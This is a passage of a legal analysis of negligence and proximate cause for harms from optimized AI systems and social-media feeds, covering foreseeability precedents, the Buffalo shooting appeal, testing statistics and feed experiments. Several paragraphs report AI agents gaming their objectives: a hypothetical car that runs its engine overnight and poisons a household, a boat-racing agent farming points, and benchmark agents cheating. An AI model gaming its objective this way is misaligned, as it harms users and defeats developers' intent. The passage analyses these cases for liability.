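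The best-known American case on foreseeability shows how hard it can be to separate the questions of duty and proximate cause. In 1924 guards of the Long Island Railroad pushed a man carrying a package of fireworks onto a moving train. The package fell and exploded, and scales farther along the platform toppled onto Helen Palsgraf. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, ruled against her in 1928 by four votes to three. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that the guards owed her no duty because they could not have foreseen danger to someone standing where she stood. Judge William Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large and that the issue was proximate cause. The difference matters in practice because judges decide duty and juries usually decide proximate cause.

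In the *Wagon Mound* cases from Sydney, liability depended on whether the kind of harm was foreseeable. In 1951 a ship's crew let furnace oil leak into the harbour, and welding at a nearby wharf set it alight. The Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for such cases, held in 1961 that the wharf's owner could not recover damages for the fire because, on the evidence, a reasonable person would have expected the oil to foul the wharf but not to burn on water. The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire sued separately with different evidence and won in 1966. The trial judge in their case had found that the leaking ship's engineer should have seen a small chance of fire. The Privy Council held that a reasonable person does not ignore a small risk of serious damage when stopping the leak would cost nothing.

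Section 29 of the third Restatement of Torts' volume on physical and emotional harm states the modern American rule without using the word "foreseeable". Defendants are liable only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct careless. In the drafters' example, a hunter hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it on her foot. Handing over the gun was careless because the child might shoot somebody, so the hunter is not liable for the injured foot. If a teenage girl sued over an eating disorder that she blamed on a recommendation feed, her lawyer would have to name the risk that made the feed's design careless. If it was the risk of steering teenagers towards material that makes them ill, her eating disorder falls within it.

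### How broadly should a court describe the harm?

Courts do not require a defendant to have foreseen the exact event that caused the harm. If they did, no developer of a learning system would ever be liable, because nobody could have foreseen that an app would show "What I eat on 500 calories a day" to a particular girl on a particular evening. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and an eight-year-old boy knocked one in. The lamp caused an explosion that nobody could have expected, and the boy was burned. The House of Lords ruled for him because burns were a foreseeable kind of injury, even though they came about in an unexpected way.

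A middle description of the harm is "harmful compulsive use". It fits the plaintiff in the Los Angeles trial, whose case against Meta and YouTube, according to SCOCAblog, concerned addictive features that harmed young users. It fits the girl less well, because she might watch for only twenty minutes a day and fall ill from what the videos show. Her lawyer would then do better to describe the harm as illness from extreme-diet material. Doctors had already published on such illness, so it is no harder to foresee than compulsive use. But a claim about what the videos show is more exposed to a Section 230 defence than a claim about hours of use.

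The plaintiff's broadest description of the behaviour would be that the system would find some way to game its proxy, the measure it was trained to optimize. Most people who train such systems would agree that this might happen, but the description leaves out the harm. The plaintiff also has to say what harm the gaming would cause in the setting where the company sold the system. That is easy for a product that summarizes medical files for insurers, but much harder for a general assistant that people use for all kinds of tasks.

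The Restatement leaves the right level of description to judgment in each case. Jurors make that judgment after the event, which tends to help plaintiffs. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, about a quarter of the people asked to decide in advance whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding said it should. Among those told that the city had gone without the precaution and a flood had followed, more than half thought the city was negligent. Jurors who know that the girl fell ill may likewise think the path from a running plan to a diet video was more obvious than it was.

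### Does emergent behaviour excuse the developer?

Several legal scholars have argued that learning systems don't fit these rules. In "Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences" (1996), Curtis Karnow wrote that networks of interacting programs would cause accidents nobody could have foreseen, leaving judges unable to pick out a proximate cause. In "Is the Law Ready for Driverless Cars?" (2018), Ryan Calo imagines a hybrid car designed to pursue fuel efficiency, with some freedom to experiment. One car learns that it does better if it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs its petrol engine overnight in the garage and kills the household with carbon monoxide. The designers had thought about crashes but never about poisoning. Calo doubts this would be an easy case even under strict liability, because courts still expect that the defendant could have foreseen the category of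 harm.

The example is weaker than it looks because a court could find the harm foreseeable. Carbon monoxide from an engine running in a closed garage is one of the oldest known dangers of cars, and people had already died after leaving keyless-ignition cars running at home. The designers in Calo's example let the software start the engine of a parked car and rewarded whatever saved fuel. A court could define the harm as carbon monoxide poisoning and treat the behaviour the software learned as how it came about, like the explosion in *Hughes*.

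Matthew Scherer, in "Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems" (2016), cites C-Path, a program that learned to predict breast cancer survival partly from the tissue around the tumour, to which pathologists had paid little attention. Such systems reach solutions that people would not consider, and Scherer suggests that courts might treat what a system learned after leaving its designers' control as a new cause that relieves the designers of liability. That would be strange for the video app's feed. When a car's brakes fail, nobody treats the failure as an outside event that excuses the carmaker. The app's model also never leaves its designers' control, since the company collects the data and retrains the model.

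Andrew Selbst's "Negligence and AI's Human Users" (2020) makes a narrower and more convincing argument about people who rely on AI tools at work, such as a doctor using software to read scans. The doctor may know that the software misreads two scans in a hundred but cannot tell which two, so being told to take more care is little help. A developer has more options, since it can retrain the system, restrict it or withdraw it.

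The opposing view is that this kind of failure is now so well documented that nobody should be surprised by its next form. In 2016 OpenAI described a boat-racing program that circled a lagoon to collect points, repeatedly caught fire and never finished the course. By 2020 researchers at DeepMind had gathered about 60 examples of specification gaming. All nine agents in Phan and colleagues' CheatBench cheated some of the time. A developer who released an agent in 2026 would find it hard to claim that specification gaming in general was unforeseeable.

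Some companies have also discussed in general terms how they might harm people. *Do Platforms Kill?* (Lavi, 2020) opens with a memo by the Facebook executive Andrew Bosworth, who accepted that connecting people might lead to someone's death through bullying or a terrorist attack and defended doing it anyway. Bosworth later said the memo was meant to provoke debate. After a white supremacist murdered nine Black people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, the child of one victim sued Meta. In a petition to the US Supreme Court, the law firm Stris & Maher (2025) argued that Meta had actually foreseen that Facebook could radicalize vulnerable people and lead them to violence.

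General warnings like these are not enough on their own to support a negligence claim. The developer of the feed that triggers migraines through a mechanism unknown to medicine knew that models exploit their proxies. If that knowledge were enough, the developer would be liable for the migraines and nearly any other harm the feed caused, which would amount to strict liability. General knowledge does justify general precautions, such as testing before release, limiting what an agent may delete, and having a person read the complaints. A company that skips these precautions is careless about the harms they would probably have caught. If no reasonable precaution would have caught the migraines, the negligence claim should fail. The EU's product liability law addresses the same problem through its development-risk defence.

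### What can testing find?

A harm that the company does expect may still not appear in its tests. Suppose that in one session in 10 million, a chatbot encourages the user to stop eating. If p is the chance per session and n is the number of test sessions, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each chatbot session has a 1 in 10 million chance of producing an incident, a company that runs 1 million test sessions has only a 9.5% chance of seeing one. If the public then uses the chatbot for 500 million sessions a day, the company should expect 50 incidents daily, or about one every half-hour.

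The company would need about 30 million test sessions to have a 95% chance of catching the behaviour at least once. If it ran 1 million sessions and never saw the behaviour, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3 in a million. At 500 million sessions a day, there could still be up to 1,500 incidents daily.

A risk of 1 in 10 million is negligible for a single user, but the company decides whether to release the chatbot to all users, and among them the harm is practically certain to occur. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords found a cricket club not liable after a ball struck a woman in the road outside. Players had hit balls out of the ground about six times in thirty years, whereas the chatbot would cause harm that many times in under three hours.

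Developers need far fewer tests to find a rare behaviour if they know which conversations to test. Suppose the behaviour occurs only when users mention dieting, which they do in one session in 1,000, and that it occurs in 1 in 10,000 of those sessions. Testing 30,000 conversations about dieting is then enough for a 95% chance of catching it, whereas testing conversations at random would take 30 million. A jury could fairly expect a large company to run 30,000 tests for a danger that doctors had written about, but not 30 million with no particular danger in mind.

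For harms that nobody thought to test for, a staged release is more useful. If the company gives the new version 1% of sessions for a week, it should expect 3.5 incidents and has a 97% chance of at least one, compared with about 350 incidents in a week at full scale. This only helps if somebody notices the incidents. Staff who read 10,000 random sessions a day would find only one every 1,000 days. At full scale, a filter that flags one session in 100,000 and catches 80% of incidents would give reviewers 5,000 sessions a day, including about 40 incidents. But someone has to decide what the filter looks for, so the company depends on complaints, doctors and outside researchers to find truly unexpected harms.

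These figures hold only if real sessions resemble the tests and the rate stays constant, neither of which is safe to assume. Users type things that testers never think of, and a feed that learns from its users can pick up a harmful pattern after release.

### What must the company do once it knows?

American product law imposes a modest duty on sellers to act after a sale. Under section 10 of the products Restatement, a seller must warn about a danger discovered after the sale if the risk is substantial, the seller can identify and reach the people at risk, and the danger is great enough to justify the burden of warning them. Section 11 imposes no general duty to recall products. The drafters thought constant monitoring too burdensome for most sellers, although courts expect it of drug makers.

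Those limits make sense for a lawnmower company that doesn't know who owns its machines after ten years. The video app's company has an account for every user, records every session and can change the ranking overnight. Its system ranks the girl's feed again each time she opens the app. Her lawyer can therefore treat each day's ranking as new conduct and apply ordinary negligence to it, without any special rule for what happens after a sale.

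A plaintiff's negligence claim can then depend on whether the injury came before or after the company learned of the harm. Suppose the chatbot's maker receives a complaint about one incident in 100. At 50 incidents a day, a complaint arrives every two days on average, and a careful company would see the pattern by the tenth, around day 20. By then about 1,000 users will have had the dangerous conversation. If managers spend another 60 days debating whether a fix would hurt engagement, 3,000 more will have it. Anyone injured among the first 1,000 may have no negligence claim if the testing and monitoring were reasonable, but anyone injured among the next 3,000 has a good one.

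If liability depended only on what a company actually knew, companies would benefit from not investigating how their systems behave. Negligence law reduces this incentive by also considering what the company should have known, though a plaintiff may struggle to prove what an investigation would have found if nobody ran one. Companies have little reason to fear that a fix will be treated as an admission of fault, because American courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove that the earlier design was careless.

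### The Buffalo shooting

In these examples, no other person's crime comes between the system and the injury. When a user commits a crime that leads to the injury, the claim is much harder to win, as the victims of a mass shooting in Buffalo, New York, found in November 2026.

On 14 May 2022, 18-year-old Payton Gendron drove more than 200 miles to a supermarket in a mostly Black neighbourhood, killed ten Black people and wounded three others. He had planned the attack for months. Survivors and relatives brought four lawsuits, which the presiding justice of New York's intermediate appeals court describes in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (Lindley, 2025). They sued Meta, Snap, Alphabet, Reddit, Discord, Amazon, Twitch, 4chan and others for negligence, unjust enrichment, and strict product liability for defective design and failure to warn.

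The plaintiffs argued that recommendation algorithms fed Gendron racist and violent material until he wanted to kill. They also argued that the platforms were addictive regardless of what they showed, and that his addiction left him isolated and open to radicalization. The addiction argument offered a way around Section 230, because the companies could have limited sessions or turned off the endless feed without removing anyone's posts.

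A trial judge let the suits go ahead in 2024. The intermediate court reversed in July 2025, over two dissents, mainly on Section 230 grounds. Lindley added that a claim based on addiction alone would fail on causation, since nobody could plausibly allege that Gendron would have murdered Black people after becoming addicted to cooking tutorials or cat videos. The objection is fair, but it does not defeat the addiction theory. A compulsion to keep scrolling might have kept him online long enough for the racist material to influence him, and an injury can have more than one proximate cause.

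For the final appeal, the plaintiffs had to explain why the murders did not break the chain of causation. Gupta Wessler's *Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2026), which the law firm filed for many of them, relied on New York cases holding that a crime does not break the chain if it was a foreseeable result of the situation the defendant created. In 2023 the Court of Appeals had refused to rule out a landlord's liability for a tenant's murder by an intruder, because a jury could consider whether a working door lock would have stopped the attack. A federal judge had also let claims over fireproofing and evacuation plans at the World Trade Center proceed, although terrorists caused the disaster. These precedents help the plaintiffs less than they seem to, because leaving a lock broken is careless precisely because an intruder might get in and attack someone, whereas limits on scrolling mainly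 protect the person who scrolls, not the people that person might attack.

According to Gupta Wessler, the plaintiffs tried to close that gap by alleging that compulsive use could lead to isolation, impulsive decisions, radicalization and violence, and that many mass shooters were young white men who spent a lot of time on the same websites. This is weak support for a causal link, since millions of young white men do the same and hurt nobody.

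The Court of Appeals ruled for the companies on 23 November 2026, by four votes to three. The fullest account, law professor Eric Goldman's *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (2026), describes an unsigned, six-paragraph majority opinion that treats two groups of defendants differently. The majority upheld the dismissal under Section 230 for Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan because the plaintiffs had called those services addictive without specifying which features made them so. The dissenters agreed that the claims against Twitch, Discord and 4chan should fail because the plaintiffs had not specified those features.

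The majority decided the claims against Meta, Alphabet and Reddit on proximate cause and left Section 230 aside. It held that the attack was "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain", so a jury had nothing to decide. In a footnote, it limited this conclusion to the unusual facts of the case, where the addictive features had allegedly harmed the shooter and not the plaintiffs directly. The New York Court of Appeals' *Case Issue Statements* (2026) lists whether platforms are products among the issues in the appeal, but the majority did not need to answer that question.

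Judge Caitlin Halligan cast one of the four votes and wrote separately. In Goldman's account, she agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged careless design of addictive products, and had "little doubt" that a plaintiff could connect a platform's design to harm to young users' mental health. But Gendron had planned his attack painstakingly, and Halligan knew of no court that had found provocative content to be the proximate cause of a violent crime. She added that the plaintiffs' case still depended on racist content, and warned that liability would spread very widely if a correlation between social media use and some harmful act were enough to establish it.

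Judge Jenny Rivera wrote for the three dissenters, who would have let the case against the larger platforms continue. Peltz (2026) reports in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* that Rivera cited Gendron's diary, in which he called himself an online "addict" whose mental health had badly declined. According to Reuters' *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting* (2026), she thought jurors should decide whether mass shootings had become common enough to put the companies on notice.

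The number of users is weak support for Rivera's argument. Among hundreds of millions of users, some will commit murder whatever the design, and a telephone company could predict the same about its customers. That kind of foreseeability should matter legally only if the design raises the rate of harm, and the plaintiffs had little evidence that it did. Rivera has a stronger argument that a jury should decide the question. New York judges are supposed to decide proximate cause themselves only when the facts allow a single conclusion, and three of the seven judges on the state's highest court reached a different conclusion from the majority.

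### Harm to users and harm that users do

The footnote and Halligan's opinion suggest a distinction between harm to users and harm that users do to others. That distinction favours the girl, because her illness would be a direct injury to a user and nobody committed a crime in causing it. The ruling is therefore little help to a company facing an ordinary claim over a young user's health, even in New York.

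Liability cannot depend only on whether the victim had an account, however. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents whose sons died in a car crash sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged teenagers to drive at 100 miles an hour. If the car had killed a pedestrian who didn't use Snapchat, the harm would still have come from the risk that made the filter dangerous. The pedestrian's family should have a much better claim than the Buffalo families, because the filter allegedly encouraged reckless driving, while Gendron formed a separate plan to kill.

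School districts are not users in the relevant sense either. Yet in the federal social media litigation, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed most of their negligence claims over the costs of students' compulsive use to proceed, but rejected those that rested on unforeseeable acts by third parties. The decision fits a rule that excludes harms caused by third parties' independent wrongdoing better than one that excludes all harms to non-users.

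Harder cases fall between these two. Suppose the girl's best friend, who has never opened the app, copies her diet and also falls ill. The friend has a reasonable claim under section 29 because the same videos led to the same kind of illness. But the videos harmed her through the girl's example, so a New York court could use the footnote's distinction between direct and indirect harm to reject her claim.

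## How can a plaintiff prove that optimization caused the harm?

A plaintiff has to prove both general causation, that this kind of objective can cause this kind of injury, and specific causation, that it did so in her case. Judge Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court explained the difference in a September 2025 ruling on the plaintiffs' experts in the social media cases. An expert on general causation only has to show that a product can cause the harm in the population or some part of it. An expert on specific causation has to know what the individual plaintiff was exposed to and what else might have made her ill.

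The girl's claim in the running example could fail at either level. Researchers might show that feeds full of diet videos make some teenagers ill, but her school nurse's notes might show that she was skipping meals a year before she installed the app. Or her doctor might be certain that the videos caused her illness, although no study has linked feed ranking to eating disorders.

### Compared with what?

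The legal test compares the feed with a careful version of the same feed, but most research compares people who use social media with people who use less of it or none. The earlier calculation shows how this difference can decide a case. Each year, 1,000 of the app's 10 million young users suffered a serious injury under the present formula, and 600 would have under the alternative. Suppose 400 would have been injured without the app, since teenagers also develop eating disorders for other reasons. The app then causes 600 injuries a year, but the choice of formula causes only 400 of them. The other 200 would happen even if the company ranked its videos carefully.

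The right comparison depends on what the plaintiff says the company did wrong. If the girl were eleven and the company had carelessly failed to check her age, the court should compare her life with the app to what it would have been without it. If the claim is instead about the app's optimization objective, the plaintiff needs evidence that the objective itself caused the harm, and there is much less of that evidence.

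### Does the formula have to double the risk?

Epidemiologists express these comparisons as a relative risk, or RR, which is the injury rate among exposed people divided by the rate among similar people who were not exposed. If 100 injuries would have happened anyway, exposure raises the total to 100 × RR. The share of injuries due to the exposure is therefore

(RR − 1) / RR.

A civil plaintiff must show that her claim is more likely true than not, so some courts have reasoned that statistics alone can prove specific causation only if the exposure more than doubles the risk. At a relative risk of exactly 2, the exposure accounts for 50% of cases among exposed people. The share is 33% at a relative risk of 1.5 and 60% at 2.5. In 1995 a federal appeals court in California used this reasoning against families who blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for birth defects. The Texas Supreme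 Court reasoned similarly about the same drug in 1997, but added that doubling was not a litmus test.

The table applies the formula to the imaginary app. It uses the earlier assumption that 300 of the 400 preventable injuries happen among users who have searched for diets or exercise, and a new assumption that this group currently suffers 450 injuries a year.

| Comparison with the present formula | Injuries now | Injuries otherwise | RR | Share due to the difference |
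|---|---|---|---|---|
| No app, all young users | 1,000 | 400 | 2.50 | 60% |
| Alternative formula, all young users | 1,000 | 600 | 1.67 | 40% |
| Alternative formula, users who searched for diets or exercise | 450 | 150 | 3.00 | 67% |
| Alternative formula, everyone else | 550 | 450 | 1.22 | 18% |

Under a strict doubling rule, the girl would win if the court compared the app with no app, which is the wrong comparison, and lose if it compared the app with the alternative formula across all young users. She would win again if her expert could show that girls who search for running plans face a higher risk than the average user. The company will object that a lawyer can keep dividing the users until some group shows a high enough risk. That is a real danger because small groups produce high numbers by chance, so the expert should pick groups that doctors or the company had reason to worry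 about before anyone saw the results.

The doubling rule is also crude. At a relative risk of 1.67, the company injures 400 people a year and pays none of them, while at 2.1 it pays everyone who falls ill, including the 48% who would have fallen ill anyway. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland pointed out in 1999 that the formula also undercounts the people harmed, because it counts extra cases but leaves out people whom the exposure made ill years earlier than they would otherwise have been. If the feed gave the girl an eating disorder at fifteen that she would otherwise have developed at nineteen, it harmed her, but a study that counted cases up to the age of twenty would show no difference.

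### Weaker proof

California's "substantial factor" test usually requires the same comparison with a careful company, although it sounds easier to meet. The state's standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it does not have to be the only cause. In most cases, judges also tell jurors that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

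Courts have relaxed the proof of causation when several defendants exposed the plaintiff to the same danger. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), the California Supreme Court held that a cancer patient need not show whose asbestos fibres started the tumour, only that a defendant's product had contributed substantially to the total dose and so to the risk. The House of Lords adopted a comparable rule for workers with mesothelioma in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). A girl who watched diet videos on three apps could argue for the same approach, since each company could otherwise blame the other two. The analogy is imperfect because doctors knew that asbestos causes mesothelioma before courts relaxed the proof of who had caused it, and nobody has established nearly as firmly that feeds can cause the harm she alleges. The EU's new product liability law goes further by letting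 courts presume causation in some technically difficult cases.

The substantial-factor test did help the plaintiffs in Los Angeles. The companies argued that an endless feed with nothing in it can't hurt anyone, so other people's posts are always a cause of the harm. Kuhl replied that the plaintiffs need to show only that the design was a substantial factor, not that the posts were harmless.

### What have experiments on feeds found?

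Several research groups have tested feeds by changing or comparing rankings within the same service, which is the comparison a plaintiff needs to prove causation. Most of them studied politics rather than health.

In an audit of Twitter published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, Milli and colleagues had 806 users rate the ten tweets that the engagement ranking put first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The ranking raised the anger that users saw in the tweets by 0.47 standard deviations and the anger they felt themselves by 0.27. (Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.) It also made them feel slightly happier. The study is about as direct a test of the objective as an outsider can run, because the same people judged both rankings. But it recorded reactions to single tweets during a survey, so it can't show whether anyone was still angry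 the next day.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 X users. For a week, a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes further down some users' feeds and added more such posts to others'. Those who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale of 100, than a control group with an unchanged feed. Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than their own control group. Seeing fewer also lowered anger during the week by about 5 points out of 100, and seeing more raised it by about as much, but the survey at the end found no lasting effect on emotions. The study is good evidence that changing a feed changes how people feel. It is weaker evidence that optimizing for engagement does harm,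 because the hostile posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones, so a formula that maximizes engagement would not necessarily favour them.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made opinions on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching it off for people who had been using it did not move their opinions back, apparently because they kept following the accounts it had led them to. Neither switch had a significant effect on wellbeing.

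That asymmetry matters in litigation because a company may cite a test in which it turned the algorithm off for some users and nobody got better. Such a test will miss the harm if the feed causes it by introducing people to accounts they then follow. The girl might keep watching diet videos on a chronological feed because the ranked one had introduced her to the people who make them. Gauthier and colleagues caution that users who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from the rest in ways the study could not measure, which might also explain part of the difference.

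In the largest of these experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 adults to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. The alternatives reduced partisan hostility by a tiny 0.027 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on wellbeing. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The most useful result for a plaintiff is that a different ranking need not drive users away, since time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day but time on X rose by 0.32.

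A company would cite both null results on wellbeing, and they count against the claim that ranking makes the average adult miserable. But they provide very little evidence about rare injuries. The imaginary formula causes four extra serious injuries a year per 100,000 users, so it would cause fewer than one a year among 9,386 people. The experiments also excluded children.

In an often-cited study during the 2020 election, academics working with Meta moved tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. The users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. In 2024 another group, led by Chhandak Bagchi, showed that Meta had used emergency measures against misinformation during part of the study, so the study did not test Facebook's usual ranking. People outside the company can rarely rule out such changes.

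In the other study, published in 2022, Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students' mental health at colleges that already had Facebook with that at colleges that did not yet have it, as the site spread between 2004 and 2006. They reported that its arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. This is some of the best evidence that a social network can harm young people. But Facebook did not introduce its News Feed until September 2006, so an engagement-maximizing feed can hardly explain the result. The researchers thought that students were comparing themselves unfavourably with others, which they could do on a site that did not rank posts.

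### The dispute over teenagers' mental health

Psychologists disagree about how much social media harms teenagers, and some of them have become witnesses. Jean Twenge, one of the plaintiffs' experts in Los Angeles, and Jonathan Haidt point to the rise in teenage depression after about 2012, when smartphones spread, and to surveys in which the heaviest users are the most depressed, especially among girls. Candace Odgers replies that teenagers may turn to social media because they are already depressed. In a 2023 study of 72 countries, Matti Vuorre and Andrew Przybylski found no sign that wellbeing fell as Facebook spread. *Declaration of Adam Sieff* (2024) lists that study and a paper by Odgers among exhibits for a court.

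Following the same teenagers over time helps to separate cause from effect. *New large study finds little evidence* (Cheng and Humphrey, 2026) describes research that weakens the claim that more hours on social media generally make teenagers ill. The study tracked 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years, according to Briefly's *Social media time does not increase teenagers' mental health problems*. But it measured time spent, while the girl's complaint is about what the app showed her.

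Randomized trials are the other side's best evidence. The meta-analysis *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* cites an earlier review in which five of seven trials found significantly less depression after people cut down. But Christopher Ferguson's 2024 meta-analysis of 27 experiments found an average effect close to zero. Haidt and Zach Rausch objected that it mixed trials lasting several weeks with very short ones, in which participants may mostly have been missing their phones. The objection is reasonable, but dividing trials after seeing their results can easily produce a false pattern.

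Some of the most striking results come from studies with weaker designs. *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* (Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues, 2025) reported that depression symptoms fell by 24.8% among young adults who gave up social media for a week. The study was not randomized, and people who expect a break to help them may report that it did. The same problem affects a British pilot with 309 households, in which teenagers reported better sleep and concentration (ICT Business, *UK Teens See Wellbeing Benefits from Social Media Restrictions*).

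Most reviewers take a position between the two camps. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that research had not shown that social media changes adolescent health at the population level, but accepted that it can harm some young people. *Social Media and Adolescent Mental Health*, a 2026 review, finds short-term benefits from cutting down but recommends longer trials with adolescents. One such trial was due to start in Bradford, in northern England, in autumn 2026. It involves about 4,000 pupils from 30 schools (Digital Watch, *UK study tests social media restrictions on children's mental health*) and lasts six weeks (Yorkshire & Humber ARC, *World first trial to reduce teen social media use launches in Bradford*).

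Experts are divided on the scientific premise behind the social media addiction verdicts, so Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) goes too far when it says that experts keep calling the premise wrong. A small average effect is also compatible with serious harm to a few people. The better criticism is that nearly all of this research concerns the amount of use. Even a clear result from Bradford would show what happens when teenagers use less social media, but not what happens when a company changes its formula.

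### What may experts tell the jury?

Judges decide which experts the jury hears. Under California law, they check whether an expert's method can support the conclusion, and let jurors choose between competing experts. In the social media addiction cases, Judge Kuhl admitted 10 of the plaintiffs' 11 experts on general causation (Bronstad, 2025, *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs' Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases*).

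She relied heavily on a 2024 case about a railway worker who died of lymphoma after years of breathing diesel exhaust. The trial judge had excluded the family's experts because no study linked diesel exhaust to that particular cancer. The appeals court reversed, reasoning that the first victims of a new danger should not lose because the medical literature is unfinished. But in a 2023 case about a diabetes drug, California courts excluded an expert who relied on a single trial to conclude that the drug causes heart failure. The trial's researchers had warned that the finding might be a false positive, and other studies had found no link.

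Kuhl accepted testimony from Gary Goldfield, for example, who reviewed five years of meta-analyses and then applied the Bradford Hill criteria. Epidemiologists use these nine considerations to judge whether a correlation is causal, such as whether the exposure came before the harm and whether more exposure brings more harm. The companies objected that he had lumped together different illnesses and platforms. Kuhl thought that was a reason to doubt his conclusions but not to exclude them. She did bar him from telling jurors what the companies knew or should have known.

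Many of the studies found harm without accounting for what teenagers were watching, so they cannot show whether content or design caused it. Kuhl's reasoning is therefore weak where she took their results to suggest that the harm comes from design features common to all the platforms. If heavy users see more diet videos, for example, such a study will find that heavy use goes with eating disorders even if the videos cause all the harm.

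The federal rule on expert evidence looks stricter since a 2023 amendment, which stresses that the side offering an expert must persuade the judge that the opinion is reliable. Gonzalez Rogers still admitted much of the plaintiffs' evidence on general causation. Hollingsworth LLP's *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026) criticizes her for this and repeats the companies' objection that the experts never reliably tied their opinions to specific design features. The article advises defence lawyers, but this objection has force. Eslinger's *Social Media Cos. Can't Nix Experts In Schools' Health Trial* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers also refused to block six experts on disruption and costs in schools.

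In March 2026 she excluded three opinions from two of the companies' experts. According to Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026), the companies therefore could not present expert testimony that social media isn't harmful to children. Hearing only one side of the scientific dispute would mislead a jury.

Specific causation concerns the plaintiff's own life. Kuhl refused to exclude evidence of other possible causes, such as sexual assault, according to Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026). Such evidence is painful for plaintiffs, but causation would be hard to judge without it. It does not always help the company, because tort law makes defendants take their victims as they find them. If an earlier trauma left the girl fragile and the feed then made her ill, the company is still liable unless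 she would have fallen ill anyway.

Plaintiffs may not always need an expert to testify about their own case. Judge Kuhl noted in her September ruling that juries can award damages for emotional distress without expert testimony. When a company lawyer told her that only an expert could identify the medical cause of a physical injury, she asked where the dividing line was, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025). A claim over an eating disorder would probably require a doctor's testimony.

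### The evidence only the company has

Companies may already hold the best evidence of the objective's effects, because they routinely test new weights against old ones, which is the comparison a court needs. They can also test on a scale that outsiders cannot match. For one week in January 2012, Facebook researchers reduced the emotional posts shown to some of 689,003 users and found that people who saw fewer positive posts wrote more negative ones. The effect was so small that an ordinary university study would have missed it.

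Plaintiffs in American courts can demand such records before trial through discovery, the process in which each side must hand over relevant documents and data. In November 2025 Reuters reported on a filing that described Project Mercury, a 2020 Meta study. According to the plaintiffs, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta then ended the project. Meta said the study's method was flawed. The study could be strong evidence of what Meta knew, but it does not isolate the effect of the algorithm's objective, because it compared using Facebook with not using it.

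Discovery is slow and contested. Companies may withhold confidential communications with their lawyers if they list them. Plaintiffs sought sanctions over Meta's list in March 2026, according to Law360's *Breathitt County Board of Education v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al*. Data about individual users can arrive shortly before trial. In July 2026, weeks before the second Los Angeles trial, Judge Kuhl barred part of a late expert report from Snap but allowed newly produced account data, according to Daily Journal's *Judge narrows expert testimony ahead of second social media bellwether trial* (2026).

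The most valuable record for the girl would be the ranking log. If the company kept the list of candidate videos, the predictions and the weights for each session, her expert could recalculate every ranking with the penalty for dangerous dieting. If a diet video ranked first 2,000 times in four months, but only 150 times in the recalculation, that would be powerful evidence. However, the recalculation is reliable only for the first few days. Had the app shown her running plans in the first week, she would have clicked on different things, and the model would have made different predictions in the second. The expert therefore has to simulate her choices as well as the formula, and the company's lawyers will attack the simulation of her choices.

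Retraining destroys some of this evidence. A company that updates its model every night and keeps only the latest version cannot later show what the March model predicted for her. Keeping the old versions is cheap. If each one takes up a terabyte, four months of nightly versions take up 120 terabytes, which cost $2,400 a month to store at two cents a gigabyte. The logs are harder to keep because they record what teenagers watched, and privacy rules push companies to delete them.

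Even with a complete archive, an expert can run the old model on old data but cannot reproduce the conditions in which it ran during those four months. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) notes that researchers may be unable to recreate the social environment when they repeat a study on a live network. By the time of the trial, uploaders will have deleted videos and the girl's friends will have moved to another app.

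American federal courts can penalize a party that fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence once it should expect a lawsuit. They can tell jurors to assume that the lost data was unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. Meta and TikTok already face thousands of claims, so they could hardly argue that they didn't expect another. A smaller company that nobody has sued can overwrite its models every night without breaking this rule. A user who falls ill may not find a lawyer until a year later, after the version she used has been overwritten.

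## What if the law requires intent or agreement?

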